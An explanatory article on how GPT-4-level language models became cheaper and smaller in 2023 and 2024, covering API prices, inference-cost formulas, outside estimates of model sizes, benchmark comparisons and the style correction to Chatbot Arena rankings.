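# How GPT-4-level AI became smaller and cheaper in 2023 and 2024

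## What GPT-4 cost in March 2023, and how the price of its output is measured

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It takes in text and images and produces text, though at first the public could give it only text. OpenAI charged by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and a million tokens of output cost $60. By the end of 2024, other models matched GPT-4 on many tests at prices ranging from a tenth of that to less than a hundredth, and some of them could run on a laptop.

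At its release, GPT-4 was well ahead of anything else on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. The two could be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, but GPT-4 did better on harder tasks. The programmer Simon Willison recalled that no other lab had produced a better model by December 2023. His review of the following year, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (2024), records how quickly that changed.

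Developers used GPT-4 through an API, which let their software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, listed the price as $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of answer, or $30 and $60 per million. These prices were for a version with a context of 8,192 tokens, the most text the model could handle at once. A version with a context of 32,768 tokens, about 50 pages, cost twice as much, at $60 per million tokens in and $120 per million out. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, charged the same four prices from 1 April, according to Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service*.

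OpenAI sold a cheaper model alongside GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $2 per million tokens of input or output. *Language models*, OpenAI's price page that spring, lists this price and equates 1,000 tokens with about 750 words. Summarizing a 1,500-word document in 375 words would therefore take about 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, which cost about 9 cents with GPT-4 and half a cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a million such documents, the bill would be about $90,000 with GPT-4 and $5,000 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

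OpenAI seems never to have cut the original model's price. According to Willison, it still cost $30 per million input tokens in December 2023, and in May 2026 OpenAI's developer documentation page, *GPT-4*, still listed $30 for input and $60 for output. The fall in price came entirely from other models that could do the same work.

### Parameters and inference

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of text. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and this is what API customers pay for. Training is expensive, but the developer pays for it once per model, while every token adds to the cost of inference.

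How much computation a token takes follows from the size. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, as Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, set out. For a model with 70 billion parameters that is about 140 billion operations, for every token of the prompt and every token of the answer. (The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which is small for large models and short texts.)

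In a mixture of experts, the developer splits much of the model into sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters that a token passes through are called the active parameters, and the arithmetic rule becomes 2 operations per active parameter per token.

### Why output costs more than input

By that rule, an input token and an output token should cost the same. OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-4's output, and there is a good technical reason, related to memory, for charging more.

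The chips can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is available from the start. They generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each new token they must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, so a 1,000-token answer needs 1,000 fetches, while a 1,000-token prompt needs only one. Pope and colleagues at Google timed this on PaLM, the company's 540-billion-parameter model. With the earlier conversation already in memory, their system took 1.9 seconds to process 64 new tokens from a user and produce a 64-token reply. At 29 milliseconds per output token, writing the reply accounts for nearly all of that time.

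Providers soften this by serving many users together, in a batch. The chips fetch the parameters once per step and use them for everyone in the batch, "like one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders", in the words of *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). A simple formula captures the effect. For a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the chip time per output token as the larger of two quantities:

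- fetching: (p × N) / (b × B)
- arithmetic: 2N / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bytes the chip can fetch per second, and C the operations it can do per second. Batch size appears in just the first line, so adding requests makes each token cheaper only until fetching takes no longer than the arithmetic.

Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The H100, an Nvidia chip common in data centers, can read its 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds, so it reads Llama's parameters in about 5 milliseconds. At the rental rate that Erdil assumes, $2 an hour, serving a single user costs about $2.70 per million output tokens. With 20 users in the batch, the cost falls to about 13 cents per million tokens because they share each read. The company Fireworks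 sold the model for 20 cents per million tokens in 2024.

Measurements match the formula. In *SARATHI*, Agrawal, Panwar and colleagues (2023) ran a 13-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A6000 card. An output token took 200 times as much GPU time as an input token when the card served one request, 100 times as much with two requests, and 16.7 times as much with 18.

They stopped at 18 because no more would fit. For each user the chips must also keep a separate store of intermediate results for all the text so far, called the KV cache, and reread it at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text. For a model of more than 500 billion parameters serving 512 users with 2,048 tokens each, Pope and colleagues put it at 3 terabytes, three times the size of the model. Long texts therefore leave room for fewer users per batch. This is probably part of why GPT-4's long-context version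 was priced at double, though OpenAI gave no reason.

By 2025 good engineering had narrowed the gap a lot. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the research group LMSYS, describes serving a large Chinese open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on 96 H100s. Each server of eight chips handled 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second, a ratio of about 2.3. OpenAI's two-to-one pricing is close to that, but the ratio of prices is not a measurement of throughput. OpenAI charged the same for input and output on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the physics was no different.

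A mixture of experts saves less on fetching than on arithmetic. With one user, the chips fetch only the experts that the current token needs. In a large batch, different users' tokens need different experts, so the chips fetch nearly all of them. By Erdil's formula, if each token uses one expert in eight, a batch of 32 uses about 99% of the experts at each step. Such a model does as little arithmetic as a small model but needs as much memory as a large one, so it suits a provider with many customers much better than a person with a laptop.

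### The blended price

Two prices per model make comparison awkward, because one model may be cheaper on input and another on output. The usual fix is a blended price that counts input three times and output once. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses this weighting in its data on prices, following the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For GPT-4 it gives

(3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50 per million tokens.

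The long-context version comes to $75 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to $2.

The ratio of three input tokens to one output token is a convention, but real traffic can come close to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for one day in early 2025, reported by The Decoder, that showed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, or 3.6 to one. At that ratio GPT-4 would have cost $36.50 per million tokens, about the same as at three to one. A customer whose prompts and answers were equally long would have paid $45.

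The blended price doesn't account for discounts on cached input or for how many tokens a model uses on a task. Providers often charge less for input served from a cache, which reuses work already done on identical text, and DeepSeek served more than half of that day's input this way. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so they can be expensive per answer even when their price per token is low. Epoch AI leaves them out of its price comparisons for that reason.

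### What "GPT-4-level" means

A claim that a model matches GPT-4's capability at a lower price requires a test to compare the two. Five tests are used often. The scores below are for the original GPT-4 and come from Epoch AI's data, except on MATH, where the data only includes a score for the June 2023 version.

| Test | What it consists of | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 86% |
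| GPQA Diamond | science questions at PhD level | 33% |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks in Python | 67% |
| MATH, level 5 | the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 23% (June 2023 version) |
| Chatbot Arena | people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one; the votes yield a rating, as in chess | 1186 |

These scores are approximate. None of Epoch AI's sources had run the March 2023 model on GPQA Diamond, so the 33% is the June version's score, used because the two versions had performed similarly on other tests. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. When Epoch AI compared 33 GPQA Diamond results with Artificial Analysis's results for the same models, the two differed by 2.9 points on average, so a model that scores 35% has not clearly beaten GPT-4. OpenAI's own MMLU and HumanEval scores agree with those in the table, but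 OpenAI measured them on the base model, before the further training that produced the version it sold.

The choice of test can completely change the measured fall in price. In Epoch AI's data, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 71% on HumanEval, four points above the original GPT-4, at a blended price of $3.25. By that test alone, GPT-4-level AI became more than 90% cheaper within three months. But HumanEval no longer distinguished between the two models' abilities. Few people who used both would have called them equal, and the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored 68% on MMLU, 18 points below GPT-4, and were about 80 points below it on Chatbot Arena.

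People also use the phrase more loosely. At the end of 2024, Willison described models as "GPT-4 class" based on his own experience of using them and on Chatbot Arena, where 70 models from 18 organizations ranked above the original GPT-4. This usage is reasonable, but Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and a model can please them without matching GPT-4 on hard science questions.

### Price, cost and size

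A model's price is what the provider charges, its cost is what the provider spends on chips and power to serve it, and its size is how many parameters it has. There is fairly good evidence that these are only loosely connected, so a price that falls by half does not imply that the model is half as big.

Erdil estimated that providers of Meta's Llama 3 models, which any company may host, charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent, presumably because of competition. DeepSeek's margins look much wider. LMSYS served DeepSeek's model at a cost of about $0.20 per million output tokens, roughly a fifth of DeepSeek's list price. DeepSeek put its daily serving cost at $87,072 and said its daily revenue would be $562,027, more than six times as much, if every token sold at list price. It added that its actual revenue was substantially lower, as The News International reported in *DeepSeek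 boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. These cost figures include chip rental but leave out research, training and staff.

Cost doesn't follow from size either, because it depends on how busy the servers are. A popular model can be cheaper to serve than a smaller one that few people use. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 on the same chips cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6.

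Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 20 cents for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger model had almost nine times as many parameters but cost four and a half times as much. Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In 2026 Google launched two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, at the same price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and announced at launch that both prices would double on 1 December. Willison found the scheme "really confusing".

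GPT-4's size and cost are especially hard to infer from its price. OpenAI withheld the model's size and hardware, citing competition and safety, so every figure for its parameter count is an outsider's estimate. The launch price may not be much of a guide to cost, because OpenAI was short of capacity. It put developers on a waitlist, capped paying subscribers' use and expected to be "severely capacity constrained", and a company in that position has little reason to charge less than customers will pay. Working back from $60 per million tokens to the size of GPT-4 requires guessing both OpenAI's margin and how many users shared each batch, and either guess could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three.

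## GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o: lower prices and what they imply about size

Between November 2023 and August 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o, then an updated GPT-4o, each cheaper than the last. It published their prices and test scores but not their sizes. Outsiders have tried to infer the sizes from the prices and how fast the models produce text. According to the best-known estimate, GPT-4o has about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-4.

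### Three price cuts

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at its developer conference on 6 November 2023. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4's input price and half its output price. Its context window was also much longer, at 128,000 tokens, or more than 300 pages. By late January, over 70% of requests from GPT-4's API customers went to GPT-4 Turbo, according to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024).

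GPT-4o followed on 13 May 2024. It was twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo at half the price, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which matches the $5 for input and $15 for output that VentureBeat reported. The third cut came on 6 August, when developers who switched to a new version of GPT-4o would pay $2.50 for input and $10 for output, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024).

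| Model | Input | Output | Blended | Summarizing a million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 | $90,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | $10 | $30 | $15 | $35,000 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 | $17,500 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | $4.38 | $10,000 |

The last column assumes 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per document. The blended price fell by a factor of 2.5, then 2, then 1.7. Over the whole period input became 12 times cheaper, output 6 times and the blended price about 8.6 times. So for OpenAI's main line of models, "more than an order of magnitude" is true of input only. (Customers who had needed GPT-4's long-context version did better, since they had been paying double. Their blended price fell 17 times.)

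Fortune (2024) reported that GPT-4o's output cost 100 times less per token than GPT-4's had at launch, but by OpenAI's list prices it cost 6 times less. The figure of 100 may refer to GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model.

Prices per token understate the saving because GPT-4o splits text into fewer tokens. OpenAI's sample sentence in English took 24 tokens instead of 27, so its price fell by a factor of 9.6 rather than 8.6. The Hindi sample went from 90 tokens to 31, which made it about 25 times cheaper. These figures are only a rough guide, because OpenAI chose the samples and used just one short greeting per language.

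### Whether quality fell with the price

Scores mostly rose on OpenAI's own tests. The percentages below come from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and results. MATH here is the full set of problems, and SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions.

| Version | MMLU | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 84.7 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 83.7 | – |
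| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 73.4 | 88.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 87.2 | 49.9 | 76.6 | 91.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 88.7 | 53.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 85.7 | 46.0 | 68.5 | 90.2 | 38.8 |

OpenAI's list doesn't include the original GPT-4, but Epoch AI has an index that combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* gives the original a score of 122. The April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo scores 126, and the first GPT-4o scores 128. These gains are modest compared with the 20 points between the original GPT-4 and Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, which scores 102.

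Results outside the standard tests are more mixed. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could find and correct errors planted in clinical notes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were each right about 66% of the time on whether a note contained an error. When the prompt included a worked example, GPT-4 scored higher on writing the correction, with 0.64 against GPT-4o's 0.57. This is not strong evidence that GPT-4 was the better model, because the score measures how closely the wording resembles a reference answer, and one of the two doctors who took the test scored below both models.

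Users also complained that GPT-4 Turbo was lazy. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* describes a growing number of complaints about bad or incomplete answers, especially to requests for code. OpenAI replied on 8 December 2023 that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behavior "certainly isn't intentional". In a follow-up post, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, it said that only some kinds of prompt might be affected and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice. One developer found that the model's answers were 5% shorter when it was told that the month was December rather than May, which led to a theory that it had learned to do less work before the holidays. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* treats that theory as unproven.

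In January 2024 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce "laziness", users' term for the model leaving long programs unfinished. About ten days later, OpenAI's chief executive said the problem should be much reduced (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). OpenAI never published a measurement of the problem, before or after the fix, and HumanEval's tasks are probably too short to reveal it. GPT-4 Turbo's output cost half as much as GPT-4's, so a developer who had to ask for the full code twice saved nothing on output.

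### Erdil's estimate of GPT-4o's size

OpenAI's models grew very fast up to GPT-4. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, Sam Altman hinted at a change in April 2023, when he compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, which was a dead end. In December 2024, Erdil argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the trend had reversed and that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion parameters.

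He began with models whose sizes are public. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, and both scored above the original GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis's combined index. So by late 2024 a lab could reach GPT-4's scores with a far smaller model, though this doesn't establish whether OpenAI had done so.

He compared the speed and price of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second for each user, at $30 per million tokens. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was both faster and cheaper, at 100 to 150 tokens per second and $10 per million. Improvement in both is more informative than improvement in one, because a provider can normally trade speed for price. If it spreads a model over more chips, each user gets text faster but each token costs more. If it puts more users on the same chips, tokens get cheaper but may arrive more slowly.

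Erdil then asked what it would cost to serve GPT-4, and scaled-down copies of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour. At that price, a chip costs 0.083 cents per second. A user who receives 125 tokens per second from GPT-4o pays 0.125 cents per second, which covers the rent of 1.5 chips. A user of GPT-4 Turbo at 55 tokens per second pays 0.165 cents per second, enough for about two chips. So to break even on output, OpenAI had to deliver GPT-4o's text more than twice as fast with less hardware per user.

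The 2024 estimate used an internal Epoch AI model, but Erdil published the theory of such models six months later. When a provider splits a model across several chips, and serves few enough users that arithmetic is not the bottleneck, the time per output token is approximately

2 × L × r × t × (√G − 1) + (p × N) / (G × B).

G is the number of chips, and L is the number of layers, the stages that each token passes through. The chips must exchange results r times in each layer, usually four, and each hop between neighboring chips takes time t, about a microsecond. As before, N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter and B the bytes that a chip can fetch per second. The left-hand part is the time spent communicating, which rises as chips are added. The right-hand part is the time spent fetching parameters, which falls because each chip holds a smaller share.

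For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 80 layers and two bytes per parameter, eight H100s would need about 5.2 milliseconds per token to fetch the parameters from memory and 1.2 milliseconds to communicate with each other. That gives 156 tokens per second. Fireworks, the fastest ordinary provider in 2024, reached about 150.

Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more increases communication time by more than it reduces fetching time, so every model has a maximum speed. That speed is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the model's size. If the number of layers stays the same, a model with an eighth of the parameters can run about twice as fast.

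Erdil combined speed, price and a plausible markup to conclude that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion parameters. He added that this could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. Any error in the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 would also affect the estimate, because he estimated GPT-4o's size relative to GPT-4's.

Published prices allow a crude check on Erdil's estimate. At the blended price, the August GPT-4o cost 4.9 times as much as Fireworks charged for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. If OpenAI had the same markup and price rose in proportion to size, GPT-4o would have about 340 billion parameters, which is within Erdil's range. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI probably took a larger markup than a company selling a model that anyone can host. It could also be higher, because Fireworks's prices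 rose more slowly than model size.

### Other explanations for the speed and the price

The August 2024 price cut is the weakest evidence of a smaller model among the three cuts, since OpenAI made it within three months of launch while the scores stayed about the same. Techzine linked the cut to competition, and the new prices were just under the $3.50 and $10.50 that Google was charging for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

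GPT-4 Turbo's speed and price at launch are also weak evidence that it was smaller than GPT-4. Erdil estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, partly because he assumed that Anthropic charged a significant markup. But he noted that a very well optimized system might be able to serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, about 60 tokens per second and $15 per million output tokens, without losing money. GPT-4 Turbo ran at nearly the same speed for twice the price, so by the same reasoning it could have been as large as GPT-4. OpenAI did not have H200s in November 2023, which makes serving a model that large at that speed and price harder but not impossible. OpenAI's only explanation for the lower price at the time was that it had "optimized its performance".

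Most of the case therefore rests on May 2024, when OpenAI doubled the speed and halved the price at once. Several things other than size could have contributed:

- **Thinner margins.** These can lower a price but can't make a model faster. OpenAI also gave GPT-4o to free users of ChatGPT, most of whom had been limited to GPT-3.5-level models, and it would have been expensive to do that if only the margin had changed.
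- **Larger batches.** These also lower cost without raising speed. By Erdil's formulas, an H100 can serve about 300 requests at once, at two bytes per parameter, before arithmetic starts to slow it down. A provider that went from 30 users per batch to 300 could cut its costs by up to ten times with the same model, if the texts were short enough for everyone's KV cache to fit. Demand for OpenAI's models was growing fast, so this could be a large part of the fall in price.
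- **Better chips.** The H200 fetches data from memory about 2.4 times as fast as the A100, the standard chip when OpenAI trained GPT-4. That could account for the whole difference in speed. Erdil compared the two models at the same date, which helps, but OpenAI may have left the older model on older chips.
- **Fewer bits per parameter.** Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two, a form of quantization, halves the time spent fetching without removing any parameters.

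OpenAI credited two years of work on efficiency "at every layer of the stack", which could include any of these as well as a smaller model. It also described GPT-4o as a new model, trained from the start on text, images and sound. So OpenAI did more than run GPT-4 on better hardware, and it could have chosen a different size for the new model.

OpenAI would have had good reason to choose a smaller model. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, so a lab with a fixed budget can train a smaller model on more text. The resulting model may be slightly worse, but it costs less to serve per token, which made the trade attractive given the high demand after GPT-4's release.

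Erdil also assumes that GPT-4o is a shrunken GPT-4 with the same general design. If GPT-4o is a mixture of experts that uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 does, it could have well over 200 billion parameters in total and still be cheap to run.

One of OpenAI's own results is some evidence against GPT-4o being very small. Larger models tend to know more facts, and GPT-4o answered 39% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, while the last GPT-4 Turbo answered 24%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI selected questions for SimpleQA that GPT-4 had trouble with. GPT-4o's higher score could also mean that GPT-4 Turbo was already a smaller model, or that OpenAI had found better training text.

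GPT-4o was very probably smaller than GPT-4, and probably several times smaller. The estimate that it was eight times smaller is much less certain.

### How far speed can be trusted

Speed is unreliable for precise estimates because, given the cube root, a small difference in speed corresponds to a large difference in size. If a model has the same number of layers as GPT-4 Turbo and both run near their maximum speed on the same chips, then 100 tokens per second against GPT-4 Turbo's 55 implies that the model is one-sixth the size, and 150 implies one-twentieth. Erdil also used price, but price depends on a markup that only OpenAI knows.

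The November 2024 version of GPT-4o shows how hard it is to infer a model's size from its price and speed. OpenAI kept the August price, but Artificial Analysis found that the new version produced about 180 tokens per second, up from about 80 for the August version. It also scored lower, at 39% instead of 51% on GPQA Diamond and 69% instead of 78% on MATH. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024) reports that Artificial Analysis concluded the new version was probably a smaller model and advised developers to test carefully before switching. Artificial Analysis also noted that OpenAI's models often run fast on launch day, probably because OpenAI sets up capacity before the users arrive.

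OpenAI's own results confirm that scores fell, though by 7 points on GPQA instead of 12. But on SimpleQA the new version's score fell only from 40.1% to 38.8%. GPT-4o mini scored 9.5% on the same test. A much smaller model would probably have lost more factual knowledge, so a change in the later stages of training seems at least as likely an explanation.

The speed of the November version has also varied since its release. Erdil gave 100 to 150 tokens per second a few weeks after it came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists 187, and another edition of the page lists 150, both at the original price. Taken literally as a measure of size, the gap between 100 and 187 would mean a sixfold difference in what is supposed to be one model. The speed users see clearly depends a lot on how OpenAI runs its servers.

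### The figures in the MEDEC paper

A medical paper by Ben Abacha and colleagues, some of whom work at Microsoft, gives about 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o mini and 300 billion for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Many people believe that Microsoft accidentally revealed the models' real sizes in this paper. Kellogg, in *A medical paper from Microsoft lists the previously unknown model sizes*, thought it looked like an "incidental information leak". The idea is not absurd, since Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models.

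However, the paper rules out inside knowledge as the source of these estimates. Directly below the list, Ben Abacha and colleagues explain that they took the estimates only from public articles, cannot vouch for them, and included them just to give context for the results. A footnote links to the articles, which include newsletters and technology blogs. The Microsoft researchers belong to a health research group, and they also list a size for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Microsoft had no obvious way of knowing.

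The paper's numbers also look as if they were collected from web articles. It gives both ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 175 billion parameters, which is the known size of GPT-3. Erdil's guess for Sonnet was more than twice that. The paper also labels GPT-4o mini with the version name of the full GPT-4o.

MEDEC and Erdil both give 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, but their agreement is weak confirmation. Erdil's estimate came out earlier in the same month, and the articles behind MEDEC's figure may rest on the same rumors about GPT-4 or on similar guesses from prices. No better evidence has appeared since. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from its current range without publishing its size, and Artificial Analysis still lists its parameter count as undisclosed.

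## GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and distillation

OpenAI's main models became about 8.6 times cheaper between March 2023 and August 2024, but a small model, GPT-4o mini, brought a much bigger drop. It was released on 18 July 2024 at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, a blended price of about 26 cents, 143 times less than GPT-4's. It was even cheaper than the weaker model it replaced in ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which by then cost $0.50 for input and $1.50 for output. Yet OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) reports that the model scored 82% on MMLU, much closer to GPT-4's 86% than to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68%.

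Google already had a similar model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which it had announced in May as a lighter and faster companion to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Flash cost $0.35 per million input tokens, more than twice as much as GPT-4o mini. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Google announced in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) that it would cut the input price by 78% and the output price by 71%. For prompts under 128,000 tokens, Flash would cost $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, half of what OpenAI charged. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*, called this a pricing war and pointed out that OpenAI's customers could get the same prices if they waited up to 24 hours for their results. Google gave no technical reason for the cut, which came less than three months after it announced the model, so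 competition was probably a bigger reason than any change to Flash.

| Model | Input | Output | Blended | Summarizing a million documents | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 | $90,000 | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.75 | $1,750 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 | $1.25 | $0.50 | $1,125 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 | $600 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.075 | $0.30 | $0.13 | $300 | 78% |

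The prices are from August 2024. Claude 3 Haiku is Anthropic's small model. The MMLU scores for Haiku and Flash come from OpenAI's launch post. OpenAI stood to benefit from the comparison, but it was fair to its competitors, since it used the highest score it could find for each.

Neither GPT-4o mini nor Flash matched GPT-4 on MMLU. GPT-4o mini got 18% of the questions wrong, nearly 30% more errors than GPT-4, which got 14% wrong. On HumanEval, GPT-4o mini (87%) and Flash (72%) both beat GPT-4 (67%). This is weaker evidence of GPT-4-level ability than it seems, because a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had also beaten GPT-4 on HumanEval.

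### What is known about GPT-4o mini's size

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o mini's size. It told the news site TechCrunch that the model was about as big as three other small ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and the Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, according to *Mini but Mighty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A report on Tencent News has OpenAI calling the model "comparable" to the same three. Llama's is the only one of those sizes that is public, so the remark puts GPT-4o mini in a class of small, cheap models without giving it a number. (MEDEC's figure of 8 billion may be no more than this remark turned into an estimate.)

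GPT-4o mini's price is consistent with OpenAI's remark, since Fireworks charged 20 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, not much less than GPT-4o mini's 26 cents. Its speed fits the remark less well. Artificial Analysis measured 108 tokens per second for GPT-4o mini, 127 for Haiku, 148 for Flash and 166 for the small Llama. By the cube-root rule, the speed gap between GPT-4o mini and Llama would imply that GPT-4o mini is three or four times as large. But GPT-4o's speed has varied by more than this under a single version name, so the gap is only weak evidence against OpenAI's remark. GPT-4o ran at 63 tokens per second in the same measurements, so it's safe to say that GPT-4o mini is a good deal smaller than GPT-4o.

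### Whether people preferred it to GPT-4

OpenAI also stated at launch that GPT-4o mini outperformed GPT-4 in chat preferences on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS runs. According to a footnote, the comparison was actually between an earlier version of GPT-4o mini and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo was probably harder to beat than the GPT-4 of March 2023, so using it in the comparison doesn't weaken OpenAI's claim.

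The released version did even better, tying for first place with GPT-4o, which cost 29 times as much. Many users didn't believe the ranking. Mengchen (2024), in *GPT-4o mini rankings are collapsing*, reports that the result hurt the Arena's reputation and that some people decided it could measure only what users liked, not what models could do. OpenAI's chief executive had hinted before the release that the company had optimized the model for human preferences. The software engineer Sean Goedecke later wrote that GPT-4o mini had outranked Anthropic's Claude "despite being clearly worse".

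LMSYS responded by releasing a sample of 1,000 of the model's battles, so anyone could read the answers people had voted on. LMArena, as the Arena's organizers now call themselves, lists a viewer for these battles dated 26 July 2024, eight days after the launch. According to Mengchen, the sample let LMSYS look at how often the models refused to answer, how long their answers were and how they formatted them.

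A month later LMSYS published a correction for length and formatting. The Arena's ordinary ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and assumes that

probability that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

LMSYS fits the strengths to the votes. The correction, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds four terms inside the brackets, for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the difference is

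(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then normalizes. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens matter a lot in a 40-token answer and hardly at all in a 520-token one. Each of the four differences gets its own coefficient, which LMSYS fits to the votes along with the strengths. If people tend to vote for the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the length coefficient absorbs that tendency, and the models that write at length lose the credit for it.

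Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one unit longer on the normalized scale should win about 56% of the votes, a modest advantage but enough to reorder a crowded leaderboard.

| Model | All prompts | All prompts, corrected | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, corrected |
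|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, experimental | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 16 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 13 |

When the rankings were corrected for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th overall and from 4th to 11th on hard prompts. Formatting seems to have helped it more than length did, since correcting for formatting alone moved it to 11th overall, while correcting for length alone moved it only to 8th.

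Before the correction, GPT-4o mini ranked above all three versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Afterward it was clearly ahead of only the January version, the one in OpenAI's footnote, and on hard prompts it was behind the other two. OpenAI's statement is still correct, but GPT-4o mini's lead over the January version shrank from eleven places to two, and the statement would have been wrong if OpenAI had chosen either of the other versions. The original GPT-4 isn't among the 20 models in LMSYS's published comparison.

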